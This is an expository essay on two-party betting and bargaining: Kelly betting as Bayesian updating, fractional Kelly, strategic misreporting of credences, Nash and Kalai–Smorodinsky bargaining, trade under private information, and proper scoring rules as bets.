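When Kelly bettors bet against each other, money moves between them in the same way that Bayes' rule would move an observer's confidence between their beliefs. Suppose an observer thinks that either A's credence or B's is correct, with equal probability. If the event happens, the observer's odds become 2 to 1 in A's favour, because A gave the event twice the probability that B did. The bet divides the money in the same ratio, leaving A with 133.3 and B with 66.7. If the event does not happen, the odds become 3 to 1 in B's favour, and the bet leaves A with 50 and B with 150.

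This works for any number of agents, since each agent's wealth is multiplied by P/p when the event happens. If an agent's share of the money stands for the probability that its credence is right, then P is the event's probability on that hypothesis and p is the event's average probability across all the hypotheses. Multiplying the share by P/p is therefore Bayes' rule.

As a result, the price adjusts to the evidence even if no agent changes its credence. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth and fixed credences spread at random between 0 and 1, who bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of one half. The price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely. When the event had occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the richest agents were those with credences near two-thirds.

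They also bound how badly the price can do as a forecast, whatever happens. Log loss charges a forecast −ln(q) when it gave probability q to what actually occurred. Let L be the total log loss of the price over a series of bets, Lᵢ the total for agent i, and wᵢ that agent's starting share of the money. Then

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

The proof is that agent i finishes with a share wᵢ × exp(L − Lᵢ) of the money, which cannot exceed 1. If A and B start with equal wealth, the price's total log loss can exceed the better forecaster's by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Over a thousand bets, that averages less than 0.001 per bet. The bound holds for every agent, including the best one, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

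If A starts with 300 and B with 100, the starting weights amount to assuming that A is three times as likely to be right, though A may have inherited the money. Repeated betting soon corrects bad starting weights when credences are this far apart. If B's 0.4 is correct and they bet on a series of similar, independent events, about three bets are typically enough to cancel A's head start. In a first or only bet, A's extra money doesn't reflect past accuracy, so past accuracy can't justify A's greater influence on the price.

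*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) extends the method to forecasts that change before the outcome is known. Each time someone revises a credence, the bettors value their existing bets at a new market-clearing price, then make fresh Kelly bets as if they held that value in cash. In its example, Bob and Alice start with $50 each and forecast a basketball game quarter by quarter. Bob gives the home team an 80 percent chance of winning and Alice gives it 50, so they bet at 65 percent. After the first quarter Bob lowers his forecast to 50 percent, which cuts the value of his holdings to about $45. His forecasts stay one step behind Alice's throughout the game, and when the two agree again before the last quarter, he has lost $9.45 whichever team wins.

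A and B could use the same procedure for a contract that they reprice as news arrives. Suppose they bet at 0.6 with 100 units each and later both come to believe 0.7. A's position is now worth 0.7 × 133.3 + 0.3 × 50 = 108.3, so B can pay A 8.3 to cancel the bet. The settlement rewards A because its original belief was closer to the one they now share, and neither carries further risk.

In simulated volleyball matches, Beuoy tested whether Kelly bettors' bankrolls or average forecasting scores more accurately identified the better of two models. After one match, the bankrolls had hardly any advantage. After five matches, with winnings carried over, they were more accurate in 98 of 110 pairings. Developers could update the weights of several forecasters inside one shared AI system in the same way, with credibility in place of money.

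### Betting less than the full Kelly stake

Overrating its own judgement greatly reduces a Kelly bettor's growth rate. Aldous and Bruss calculate the effect for even-money bets on events with probabilities near one half. If the true probability is 0.5 + d and the bettor's credence is off by e, its growth rate is about 2(d² − e²), as long as it still bets. An agent that believes 0.60 when the truth is 0.55 stakes 20 percent of its wealth instead of 10, and its growth rate falls to about zero even though every bet is in its favour. A larger error in the same direction makes its wealth shrink.

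Many gamblers therefore stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, often half. Beygelzimer and colleagues found a neat interpretation of this habit. Staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is exactly the same as making a full Kelly bet with the credence

λP + (1 − λ)p

At a price of 0.6, A's half-Kelly stake is 25, the same as a full Kelly bettor with a credence of 0.7 would stake. A half-Kelly bettor in effect averages its own credence with the market price. Giving the market some weight is often sensible, since in an online forecasting contest that the paper cites, the average of all entries beat 99.7 percent of the participants.

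When all the bettors do this, the price is still an average of their credences, but each bettor's weight is its wealth multiplied by its λ. Past outcomes also have a less lasting effect on the price. In a simulation with λ at 0.2, the price stayed volatile and tracked a frequency that gave recent outcomes more weight.

An agent unsure of its λ can learn it by treating its own view and the market's as two forecasts and moving weight to whichever has been more accurate. If it starts with half its weight on each, it can never lose more than half its wealth.

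### What a false credence gains

All these results assume that agents take the price as given. With only two agents that is a poor assumption, because A's report moves the price halfway to wherever A puts it. The rule is not truthful. If A reports r and B honestly reports 0.4, the price is (r + 0.4)/2, and A's expected log growth by its real credence is

0.8 × ln(r/p) + 0.2 × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

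Setting the derivative to zero gives r² − 4.4r + 2.56 = 0, so A does best by reporting 0.69.

| | A reports | B reports | Price | A stakes | B stakes | A's growth | B's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 50 | 33 | 0.092 | 0.081 |
| Only A shades | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 32 | 27 | 0.112 | 0.042 |
| Both shade | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 27 | 17 | 0.060 | 0.072 |

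The lie raises A's growth from 0.092 to 0.112 and cuts B's by about half. As with exponential utility, a liar stops well short of reporting the other side's credence because a lower report also shrinks the bet. Anthropelos similarly found that agents who care about the average and variance of their wealth do best to report a mixture of their own belief and the others'.

If both agents misreport their beliefs until neither can gain by changing its report, the pot is about half as large as it would be under honest reporting, and both agents' wealth grows more slowly. For any two Kelly bettors with equal wealth, the resulting price is the geometric mean of the odds they actually believe, whereas honest reports would give the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. Bettors commonly propose both averages.

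A richer agent has more to gain from lying, because it gets the worse price when both agents report honestly and its report has more weight in setting that price. With 300 units against B's 100, A does best by reporting 0.65. This lowers the price from 0.70 to 0.59, raises A's growth from 0.026 to 0.048, and cuts B's from 0.192 to 0.072.

Betting cautiously can have nearly the same effect as lying about a forecast. If A reports 0.8 honestly but stakes only half the Kelly amount, while B makes full Kelly bets, the price falls to 0.53 and A's growth is 0.111. B would find it hard to tell whether A doubts its own forecast or is trying to get better terms.

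### Fairness to one's possible selves

The usual argument for Kelly betting relies on a long series of bets. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has given an argument that applies to a single bet and appeals to fairness between an agent's possible future selves. Suppose a bettor with $100 thinks a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads and can bet either way at even odds. The bettor has two possible future selves, one who sees heads and one who sees tails. To maximise expected money, the bettor would put all $100 on heads, which leaves the self who sees tails with nothing.

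Garrabrant proposes treating the tails-self as the rightful owner of 40 percent of the money. The heads-self then bets its $60 on heads and the tails-self bets its $40 on tails. The two bets partly cancel, leaving a $20 bet on heads, which is the Kelly stake.

The same reasoning makes it unimportant whether bettors are treated as separate agents or as one. A second bettor with $100 who gives tails a 90 percent chance would stake $80 on it, bringing the two bettors' net stake to $60 on tails. A single agent with $200 and the average of their credences, 65 percent for tails, would make the same bet. If everyone instead put all their money on the side they thought likelier, the two bettors' stakes would cancel out, while the single agent would stake $200 on tails.

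A reader objected that the explanation works only if both sides of every event are offered at the same odds. If a bookmaker pays 95 cents profit on each winning dollar, the selves waste money by betting against each other, and the heads-self ends up with $117 and the tails-self with $78. Garrabrant answers that in this case the selves should bargain, with weights equal to their probabilities and zero money as the disagreement point. This bargain again maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. The bettor stakes $17.89 on heads, so the heads-self still gets $117 and the tails-self gets $82.11.

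The repair works, but it complicates the argument. The bettor must now accept a particular bargaining rule and disagreement point, and a different choice of either could give a different stake. The objection is weaker between A and B, because either can take either side at the agreed price. The argument also covers only how A should treat its own possible selves, not whether A treats B fairly.

### Kelly betting when there is only one bet

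An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth should make Kelly bets however many times it bets. Whether other agents should do so is disputed. Kelly wrote that his criterion rested only on the way repeated bets compound, not on the value the gambler attached to money. He added that a gambler whose wife let him bet one dollar a week, without reinvesting his winnings, should maximise his expected money on each bet. On Kelly's own account, then, an agent making a single deal has no reason to use his rule.

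Economists have objected to the rule even for long series. Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971, accepts that a Kelly bettor is virtually certain to finish ahead if the sequence is long enough, but argues that this does not mean the bettor has maximised its expected utility. For a family of common utility functions, Samuelson shows that the Kelly strategy is worse than the best strategy, and not even a good approximation to it, for any number of rounds.

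Ten double-or-nothing bets, each with an 80 percent chance of winning, show how both claims can be true. An agent that starts with $100 and stakes everything each time has an expected final wealth of about $11,000, but an 89 percent chance of ending with nothing. A Kelly bettor stakes 60 percent of its current wealth each time and has an expected final wealth of about $2,170, with a median of $687. A risk-neutral agent prefers the first strategy because its expected wealth is higher, and the gap grows with more rounds.

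In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) concedes Samuelson's theoretical points but defends Kelly betting in practice. He reports 1,000 simulated runs, each starting with $1,000 and consisting of 700 bets with a 14 percent edge. Full Kelly betting multiplied the money more than a hundredfold in 166 runs, but left $18 in the worst run. Half-Kelly betting achieved a hundredfold gain only once, but its worst result was $145, and it made a profit in 954 runs, compared with 870 for full Kelly.

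In the forum post *Kelly isn't just about logarithmic utility*, SimonM says they have no real sense of their own utility function but want to act in ways they can repeat without risking ruin. An investment that gains 50 percent or loses 40 percent with equal chances has a positive expected return. Yet someone who keeps all their money in it loses 10 percent over a typical pair of rounds, one gain and one loss, while someone who keeps a tenth of their money in it gains 0.8 percent.

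Abram Demski replied in *Kelly is just about logarithmic utility* that such arguments plan for the typical outcome and ignore rare, enormous winnings, which a risk-neutral agent should count. He argued that anyone who finds all-in betting absurd over many rounds has learned something about their own preferences and should find it absurd in a single round too. Demski had expected a long series of bets to push most cautious agents towards logarithmic behaviour whatever their utility function. He gave this up because an older result by the economist Jan Mossin shows that, for many utility functions, the best choices are the same however many rounds remain. He still thought Kelly was a decent rule of thumb because people's utility seems roughly logarithmic in money.

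Ole Peters tries to do without utility. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* shows that, when gains multiply, maximising expected logarithmic utility is mathematically the same as maximising one bettor's growth rate over time. Demski objects that choosing to average the growth rate instead of the money gained already introduces the logarithm.

When two agents settle a single contract, their Kelly stakes depend heavily on what counts as their wealth. If A's 100 units are all it will ever have, a Kelly stake of 50 at a price of 0.6 is a reasonable precaution. If the 100 units are a small allowance from a company with 100,000, losing them hardly changes the logarithm of the company's wealth, and a Kelly bettor acting for the company would stake all 100. If B is willing to take the other side of that larger bet, each agent's subjective gain will be twice what it would be if A staked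 50.

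## Nash bargaining over the gains each side expects

Kelly bettors in a market each take the price as given. Two agents who can bet only with each other can negotiate the price and both stakes together, and either can walk away. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for such situations. It measures every possible deal against the disagreement point, which for a side bet means no bet and no gain, and picks the deal with the largest product of the two agents' gains. Each gain uses that agent's own credence, so for A and B the rule maximises

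(0.8b − 0.2a) × (0.6a − 0.4b)

Nash derived the product from four conditions. The deal must be efficient, meaning no other available deal gives both agents more. If swapping the two agents would leave the set of possible gains unchanged, they must gain equally. The choice must not depend on the zero or unit of either agent's utility scale, since both are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. Finally, if the agents would pick a certain deal from a list, they must still pick it from a shorter version of the list that includes it. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives.

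### Stakes capped at 100

Suppose A and B are risk-neutral and neither can stake more than 100. If A stakes its full 100 and B stakes b, the product of their expected gains is (0.8b − 20) × (60 − 0.4b). This is zero when b is 25 or 150 and largest halfway between, when b is 87.5. The price is then 0.533, and A expects to gain 50 and B expects to gain 25.

The same numbers show why the four conditions lead to this deal. Dividing A's gains by 50 and B's by 25 changes only the units. The Nash deal then gives each agent 1, and no bet within their budgets gives them more than 2 in total. If A and B could reach every pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less, their situation would be symmetrical and they would have to choose 1 each. Their actual options are a smaller set that still includes this deal, so by the last condition they must choose it there too. The proof works for any set of deals in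 which the agents can also mix deals by lottery, because if the rescaled gains from some deal added up to more than 2, a mixture of it with the Nash deal would have a larger product than the Nash deal does.

The Nash deal gives A twice as much as B. Two other well-known rules divide the gains more evenly:

| Rule | A stakes | B stakes | Price | A's subjective gain | B's subjective gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
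| Nash | 100 | 87.5 | 0.533 | 50 | 25 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 100 | 75 | 0.571 | 40 | 30 |
| Equal gains | 100 | 66.7 | 0.600 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The equal-gain rule gives a unit of expected money the same weight whoever gets it, while Nash's rule compares percentage changes in each side's gain. If B raises its stake by one unit from the equal-gain deal, A's gain rises by 0.8, or 2.4 percent, and B's falls by 0.4, or 1.2 percent. Under Nash's rule, B's stake rises until the two percentages are equal, at a stake of 87.5.

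In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a rule based on the most each agent could expect to gain. If B only expected to break even, A could expect to gain 66.7 by staking 66.7 against B's 100. If A only expected to break even, B could expect to gain 50 by staking 25 against A's 100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky deal gives each agent the same share of its maximum, here 60 percent, and the same expected return on its stake, here 40 percent. The two rules, equal shares of the maximum and equal expected returns, give the same deal whenever risk-neutral bettors have equal budgets and their credences lie on opposite sides of 0.5.

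Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's condition about removing deals from the list with a requirement that new options never make an agent worse off, as long as neither agent's maximum changes. Nash's rule violates this requirement. Suppose a betting platform caps the pot at 175. The Nash deal is 100 against 75, with gains of 40 for A and 30 for B. If the platform lifts the cap, every earlier bet is still available and neither maximum changes, but the Nash deal moves to 100 against 87.5 and B's gain falls from 30 to 25. The Kalai–Smorodinsky deal is 100 against 75 in both cases.

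The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has a drawback too, because a larger budget can reduce a side's gain. If B's budget rises from 100 to 150, A's maximum gain rises to 100, and the deal becomes 100 against 87.5. B then gains 25 instead of 30, though it does not stake its whole budget. The Nash deal does not change.

The three rules disagree here only because the caps limit how the agents can share the gains. Suppose the caps apply to the bet alone and A has other money. The agents could then bet 100 against 100 for the largest total gain, 80, and A could pay B 20 whoever wins the bet. Each would gain 40, and all three rules would choose this deal. Nash similarly argued that bargainers with a common medium of exchange should make equal profits in money.

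The agreed price depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side would get without a deal, as well as on the bargaining rule. In the delivery contract described earlier, the buyer pays a price x if the goods arrive on time and nothing if they are late, so the supplier expects to gain 0.8x − 70 and the buyer 40 − 0.4x. Nash's rule sets x at 93.75, halfway between the lowest price the supplier would accept, 87.5, and the highest the buyer would pay, 100. The supplier then expects to gain 5 and the buyer 2.5. If another customer offered the supplier an expected profit of 4, the supplier's lowest acceptable price would rise to 92.5, which would raise the Nash price to 96.25 and reduce the buyer's expected gain to 1.5.

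### An equal share of what each could hope for

In *Agreeing to Spin the Subjective Roulette Wheel*, a University of Manchester discussion paper, Webb (2010) derives the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule from the idea of a "subjectively fair compromise", in which each person ends up the same fraction of the way from their disagreement outcome to their best possible outcome. Webb also requires that nobody do worse than they would without a deal, and that no other compromise of this kind be better for both.

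Webb measures the fractions using bets on an event that both people accept as a yardstick, such as a coin toss. For example, a bet might pay a person 400 on heads and 100 on tails. An amount z is halfway between these prizes in utility if the person likes a second bet exactly as much as the first. The second bet replaces the 400 with a sure sum that the person values the same as a bet paying 400 on heads and z on tails. It replaces the 100 with a sure sum that they value the same as a bet paying z on heads and 100 on tails. For someone with logarithmic utility, z is 200, whatever probability they give to heads. Two people can therefore use the same coin toss even if they disagree about how likely heads is.

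Webb rejects two simpler ideas of fairness. Equal sums of money ignore how much each person values money, and equal utility requires a common unit, which utility itself lacks but the fractions provide. Webb argues that the best outcomes should affect the result even though nobody will get them, because any talk of compromise involves what each person would choose as a dictator.

A different test of fairness supports Nash's rule. Under this test, as Webb describes it, someone can reject a proposal if their complaint is proportionally stronger than the other person's complaint about the alternative. At the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal, A could ask for the Nash deal because A's gain would rise by 25 percent and B's would fall by only 17 percent. No such complaint succeeds against the Nash deal. Webb still prefers the compromise rule because it always gives an answer in settings without lotteries.

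### Agents who dislike risk

If the agents are risk-averse, Nash's rule multiplies gains in expected utility instead of expected money. For two Kelly bettors with 100 each, it maximises the product of their expected log growth:

(0.8 × ln(1 + b/100) + 0.2 × ln(1 − a/100)) × (0.4 × ln(1 − b/100) + 0.6 × ln(1 + a/100))

In the Nash bargaining solution, A stakes about 50.4 against B's 32.8, at a price of 0.606. This is close to the Kelly market outcome of 50 against 33.3, but slightly better for B. A's expected growth rate is 0.087 and B's is 0.086, compared with 0.092 and 0.081 in the market.

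Exponential-utility agents with equal risk tolerance t have an exact solution. Let X be what B pays A in a given outcome, with a negative X meaning that A pays B. Let P and Q be the probabilities that A and B gave to that outcome. Without a bet, each agent's utility is −1, so their gains in utility are

A's gain = 1 − the sum of P × exp(−X/t) over both outcomes

B's gain = 1 − the sum of Q × exp(X/t) over both outcomes

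To maximise the product, set its derivative with respect to X to zero in each outcome:

B's gain × P × exp(−X/t) = A's gain × Q × exp(X/t)

If the two gains are equal, they cancel, which leaves

X = (t/2) × (ln P − ln Q)

Substituting this back makes both gains equal to 1 minus the sum of √(PQ), so the assumption holds. A forecast's logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened, so the Nash deal pays half the risk tolerance times the difference between the agents' scores.

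If each agent has a risk tolerance of 100, B pays 50 × ln(0.8/0.4) = 34.7 if the event happens, and A pays 50 × ln(0.6/0.2) = 54.9 if it does not. Each agent would accept a guaranteed 9.2 in place of its side of the bet. The agents' positions are symmetrical when their gains are measured in guaranteed money, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and an equal division of that money give the same deal.

When one agent is richer or more tolerant of risk, bargaining and the market give quite different terms. The last column shows the guaranteed payments that A and B would accept in place of the bet:

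| Agents | Rule | A stakes | B stakes | Worth to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, 100 each | Market | 50.0 | 33.3 | 9.6 and 8.4 |
| | Nash | 50.4 | 32.8 | 9.1 and 9.0 |
| Kelly, A has 300 and B has 100 | Market | 100.0 | 42.9 | 7.8 and 21.2 |
| | Nash | 91.9 | 46.7 | 13.1 and 14.9 |
| Exponential, tolerance 100 each | Market | 55.6 | 34.0 | 8.6 and 9.8 |
| | Nash | 54.9 | 34.7 | 9.2 and 9.2 |
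| Exponential, A's tolerance 300 and B's 100 | Market | 96.6 | 37.8 | 5.7 and 20.8 |
| | Nash | 88.7 | 45.7 | 13.5 and 13.0 |

In a market, B gets most of the gain when A is richer or more risk-tolerant. In bargaining, each needs the other's consent, and the gains come out nearly equal.

### Joint decisions by people who disagree

In *Elements of multi-Bayesian decision theory*, Zidek and Weerahandi (1983) applied Nash's rule to a group of people who each revise their credences by Bayes' rule and have different beliefs and values, but must make one decision together. The rule suits such a group because it doesn't require comparing one member's utility with another's. De Waal, Groenewald and colleagues (1984) point out in *Multi-Bayesian Estimation Theory* that no satisfactory general method exists for such comparisons.

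They also show that the group may have to choose at random if its members want things that are too far apart. Suppose two statisticians must publish a single estimate. Each values their favourite figure at 1, and the value of other figures falls towards 0 along a bell curve as they get further from it. If the favourites are at most two standard deviations apart, the midpoint is the best compromise. If they are four standard deviations apart, the midpoint is worth only 0.14 to each statistician, while a coin toss between the favourites is worth 0.50. A and B never need such a lottery, because they can reach any mixture of two bets by adjusting their stakes.

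This use of chance means that no single consistent set of preferences can explain the choices Nash's rule makes. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives an example in which an arbitrator must award one item to one of two people, and Nash's rule prescribes a coin toss. A decision maker with consistent preferences would toss a coin only if both awards were equally good, and would then be just as willing to make either award directly, whereas Nash's rule permits only the toss. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the same inconsistency.

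In *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo (2021) study experts who share the same goals but disagree about which policy will achieve them. They prove that Nash's rule picks the policy that a single planner would pick using a weighted average of the experts' credences. The weights are inversely proportional to what each expert expects to gain from the chosen policy. An expert who expects to gain half as much as a colleague therefore gets twice the weight, which makes the group cautious.

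They also find that the group should bargain before new evidence arrives. In a version of their example, each of two treatments has a value of 1 if it suits the disease and −2 if it does not, and doing nothing has a value of 0. Each expert is 80 percent sure that a different treatment is the right one. A test identifies the right treatment 80 percent of the time. If the experts agree in advance to follow the test, the expected value is 0.4 whichever of them is right. If they wait for the result, the expert it contradicts is only 50 percent sure of the other treatment, so expects it to do harm on average and refuses it. The patient then goes untreated, which is worse than the expected 0.4 whichever expert is right. Agreeing in advance helps only if neither side can reopen the agreement after seeing the result.

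### How lying pays

Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences, and de Waal and colleagues note that the theory rules out bluffing. If the agents can misstate their credences, the rule gives little protection against this. The table shows what happens in the capped bet when B honestly reports 0.4 and A reports lower and lower credences. The gains are calculated from the agents' real credences.

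| A reports | A stakes | B stakes | Price | A's real gain | B's real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 87.5 | 0.533 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 96.4 | 0.509 | 57.1 | 21.4 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 100 | 0.500 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.50 | 83.3 | 100 | 0.455 | 63.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.41 | 68.1 | 100 | 0.405 | 66.4 | 0.8 |

As A's report approaches 0.4, A's gain approaches 66.7, the most it could get from any bet B would accept. The same lie also works against the arithmetic mean, which is the equal-gain price, and against the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

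Risk aversion limits how far an agent should misreport its credence. For exponential-utility agents with a tolerance of 100, A's best report against an honest B is 0.69, whose log-odds are two-thirds of the way from B's credence to A's own. The resulting bet is 32.6 against 27.1. It is worth 12.0 to A, instead of the 9.2 A would get by reporting honestly, and B's value falls to 4.4. If both agents adjust their reports until neither can gain by changing its own, they report 0.72 and 0.51. The pot is then exactly half the size it would be with honest reports, and the bet is worth 6.4 to A and 7.3 to B.

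Agents can also lie about how much they dislike risk. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, reviews earlier results for cases where everyone knows how the bargainers rank the outcomes but not how they feel about risk. Under both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, people do better against a more risk-averse opponent, so each gains by claiming to dislike risk less than they do. When two people use Nash's rule to divide a single good, both claim as little risk aversion as they can and get equal shares.

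If people can misstate any part of their preferences, their lies can produce a market outcome. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed this game for two people dividing several goods, and Kıbrıs extended the analysis to people who already own goods and want to trade. A bet fits this framework because money if the event happens and money if it does not can be treated as two different goods.

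Suppose both Kelly bettors, with 100 each, claim to be risk-neutral with a credence of 0.6. These claims imply that they are indifferent among all bets at a price of 0.6, so they also name the bet they want, 50 against 33.3, which is the Kelly market outcome. Neither can gain by changing its claim. Because B claims to reject any price below 0.6, A can do no better than its Kelly bet at 0.6, and the same reasoning applies to B. When A has 300, the same kind of lying leads to the market bet of 100 against 42.9, which is worth 7.8 to A, compared with 13.1 from honest bargaining.

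### Deals lost to private information

These problems are only partly due to the rule. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under certain conditions no bargaining procedure can secure every trade that would benefit both sides. In their model, a seller owns one indivisible object that a buyer might want. Each knows what the object is worth to them but sees the other's valuation only as a random draw from a known range. The two draws are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap. Both people are risk-neutral, neither will take part if they expect to lose by it, and no outsider adds money.

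The theorem covers every kind of haggling, because any procedure has an equivalent in which both people honestly report their values to a broker, who then acts as they would have. One way to remove the motive to lie is to charge the buyer the seller's value and pay the seller the buyer's value. Each then gets the whole gain from the trade, so someone else has to supply an amount equal to that gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that every efficient and honest procedure needs outside money.

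A bet can be structured as a sale, in which B sells A a ticket that pays 100 if the event happens. If A's credence is 0.8 and B's is 0.4, the ticket is worth 80 to A and 40 to B. Suppose each agent thinks the other's credence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one procedure, both name a price in secret, and if A's is higher they trade at the average. In equilibrium, each agent names two-thirds of what the ticket is worth to it, plus 25 for B and 8.3 for A. B asks 51.7 and A offers 61.7, so they trade at 56.7. If A's credence were 0.6, it would offer 48.3 and the deal would fail, even though the ticket would be worth 20 more to A than to B.

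In general, these agents trade only if their credences differ by at least 0.25. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure gives a higher expected total gain in this case. The deals they lose are the least valuable ones, and the agents still get 84 percent of the gain they would get if both were fully honest.

Language-model agents face a similar problem in *PieArena* (2026), a set of test negotiations in which an inventor and a firm privately disagree about a product's chance of regulatory approval.

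The theorem assumes that everyone knows in advance who is the buyer and who is the seller. In a side bet, either agent could take either side, which can remove the obstacle. Suppose the pot is fixed at 100, the other assumptions still hold, and both agents name a price in secret. Whoever names the higher price bets on the event, at the average of the two prices. In equilibrium, each names one-sixth plus two-thirds of its credence, so A names 0.70 and B names 0.43. The agent with the higher credence therefore always bets on the event. But both must commit to betting before they know which side they will take. If A met an agent with a credence of 0.9, A would have to bet against the event at 0.73 and would expect to lose 6.7.

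Dropping other assumptions can also change the result. If the possible values have gaps, a fixed price may be enough for efficient trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of an object worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. At a price of 2, they make every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade is also possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk.

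Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, consider a price set from outside and ask only for the trades that both parties would want at that price. They show that honesty and efficiency are then compatible for a single object but not for several units of the same good. Two agents who accept or reject a bet of fixed size at a preset price therefore have no reason to lie, but honesty and efficiency conflict again if they must also settle how much to bet. A preset price can also rule out good deals, but McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that it can still capture at least half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

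Bargaining theory is still useful when requiring honesty limits what the agents can achieve. *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms* (2025) treats the choice of a truthful procedure as a bargaining problem. The parties use Nash's rule or another one to choose among the pairs of expected gains that truthful procedures can deliver.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Two honest agents may still disagree about which rule is fair. If each insists on its own, they make no deal, but an agent that accepts every profitable offer encourages the other to keep almost everything. *Abadarian Trades* (Udell, 2022), a forum post that takes its idea from a work of online fiction, recommends that an agent always accept an offer it considers fair, and accept an unfair one with a probability just low enough that the proposer would have expected more from a fair offer. If an equal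 split would give each side 6 and someone proposes 7 for themselves and 5 for the other, the other should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7, so that the proposer expects slightly less than 6.

Suppose B thinks equal gains are fair and A proposes the Nash deal. Equal gains would give A 33.3, and the Nash deal would give it 50, so B accepts with a probability just under two-thirds. A's expected gain is then slightly less than 33.3, so A doesn't benefit from asking for more than B thinks is fair. If A sincerely believes in Nash's rule, the two still reach a deal most of the time. But because B sometimes refuses, its own expected gain from the offer falls from 25 to less than 16.7.

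In a comment on the post, Tom Shlomi described how two such agents can avoid an outright refusal. Each receives slightly less than the other considers fair for it, so A gets just under 33.3 and B just under 25. He suggested a lottery over the two proposals and no trade. A and B could get the same result with a smaller bet, in which A stakes about 83.3 against B's 62.5. Neither gains by demanding more, and they lose only part of the value of a deal.

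Another commenter, Dagon, objected that announcing such a policy is an attempt to win the race to commit first, not a way to avoid it. An opponent that has already committed to an unfair split, or that ignores the policy, will not change its offer, and both sides then lose a deal that would have benefited them. The policy is more promising if the agents expect to meet again or can predict each other's responses.

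Judging whether an offer is fair also requires knowing what the proposer stands to gain. If A falsely claims a credence of 0.5 and offers to stake 81.8 against 100, each side appears to expect a gain of 9.1, so B considers the offer fair and accepts it every time. Under its real credence, A expects to gain 63.6. Shlomi acknowledged this weakness and cited a general theorem about rules that nobody can manipulate by lying. Such rules can do little more than let one party dictate the outcome, choose between two outcomes fixed in advance, or draw lots among rules of these kinds.

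## Two-party bets settled by a scoring rule

Averaging, Kelly betting and Nash bargaining all give an agent a reason to misreport its credence. One remedy is a proper scoring rule, which scores a stated probability against the outcome and gives an honest report the best expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces these rules to meteorologists of the 1950s, who wanted to reward honest forecasts and compare forecasters' accuracy. Two agents can turn a scoring rule into a bet by agreeing that whoever scores worse pays the other the difference between their scores.

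### Why an honest forecast scores best

The Brier score, also known as the quadratic score, is 1 − (y − x)², where y is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. An agent with credence P that reports y has an expected score of

1 − P(1 − y)² − (1 − P)y² = 1 − P(1 − P) − (y − P)²

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when y = P and otherwise lowers the expected score by the square of the difference between y and P. A therefore maximizes its expected score by reporting its true belief. If A believes the probability is 0.8 but reports 0.7, its expected score falls by 0.01.

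*Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2012) gives the logarithmic score as its other example of a proper rule. This score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Its expected value is P × ln(y) + (1 − P) × ln(1 − y), which is also highest at y = P.

### Paying the difference

As Chen and colleagues note, multiplying every score by the same positive number keeps a rule proper, so the agents can choose how much money a point is worth. Suppose A and B use the Brier score, their forecasts are 0.8 and 0.4, and a point is worth 100. If the event happens, A's score is worth 96 and B's is worth 64, so B pays A 32. If it does not, A's score is worth 36 and B's is worth 84, so A pays B 48. In effect, A has bet 48 against B's 32 that the event will happen, at a price of 0.6. A commenter on *Even Odds* described the rule as each side paying the other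 the square of its own surprise, meaning the gap between its forecast and the outcome.

Both agents do best to report their true beliefs because neither agent's report affects the other's score. Subtracting B's score changes how much A receives but not which report is best for A. Kilgour and Gerchak built payments of this kind in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004) and listed betting as one use. Witkowski and colleagues show that honesty remains best even if an agent suspects that the other is better informed. But such an agent may expect to lose, in which case it should decline to bet.

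The payment must depend on how far apart the scores are. Witkowski and colleagues consider two forecasters who give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 and compete for a fixed prize for the higher score. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which it thinks has a 20 percent chance. If it instead reported slightly more than 0.9, it would win whenever the event happens, which it thinks has an 80 percent chance. The winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest run by the data-science platform Kaggle said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries.

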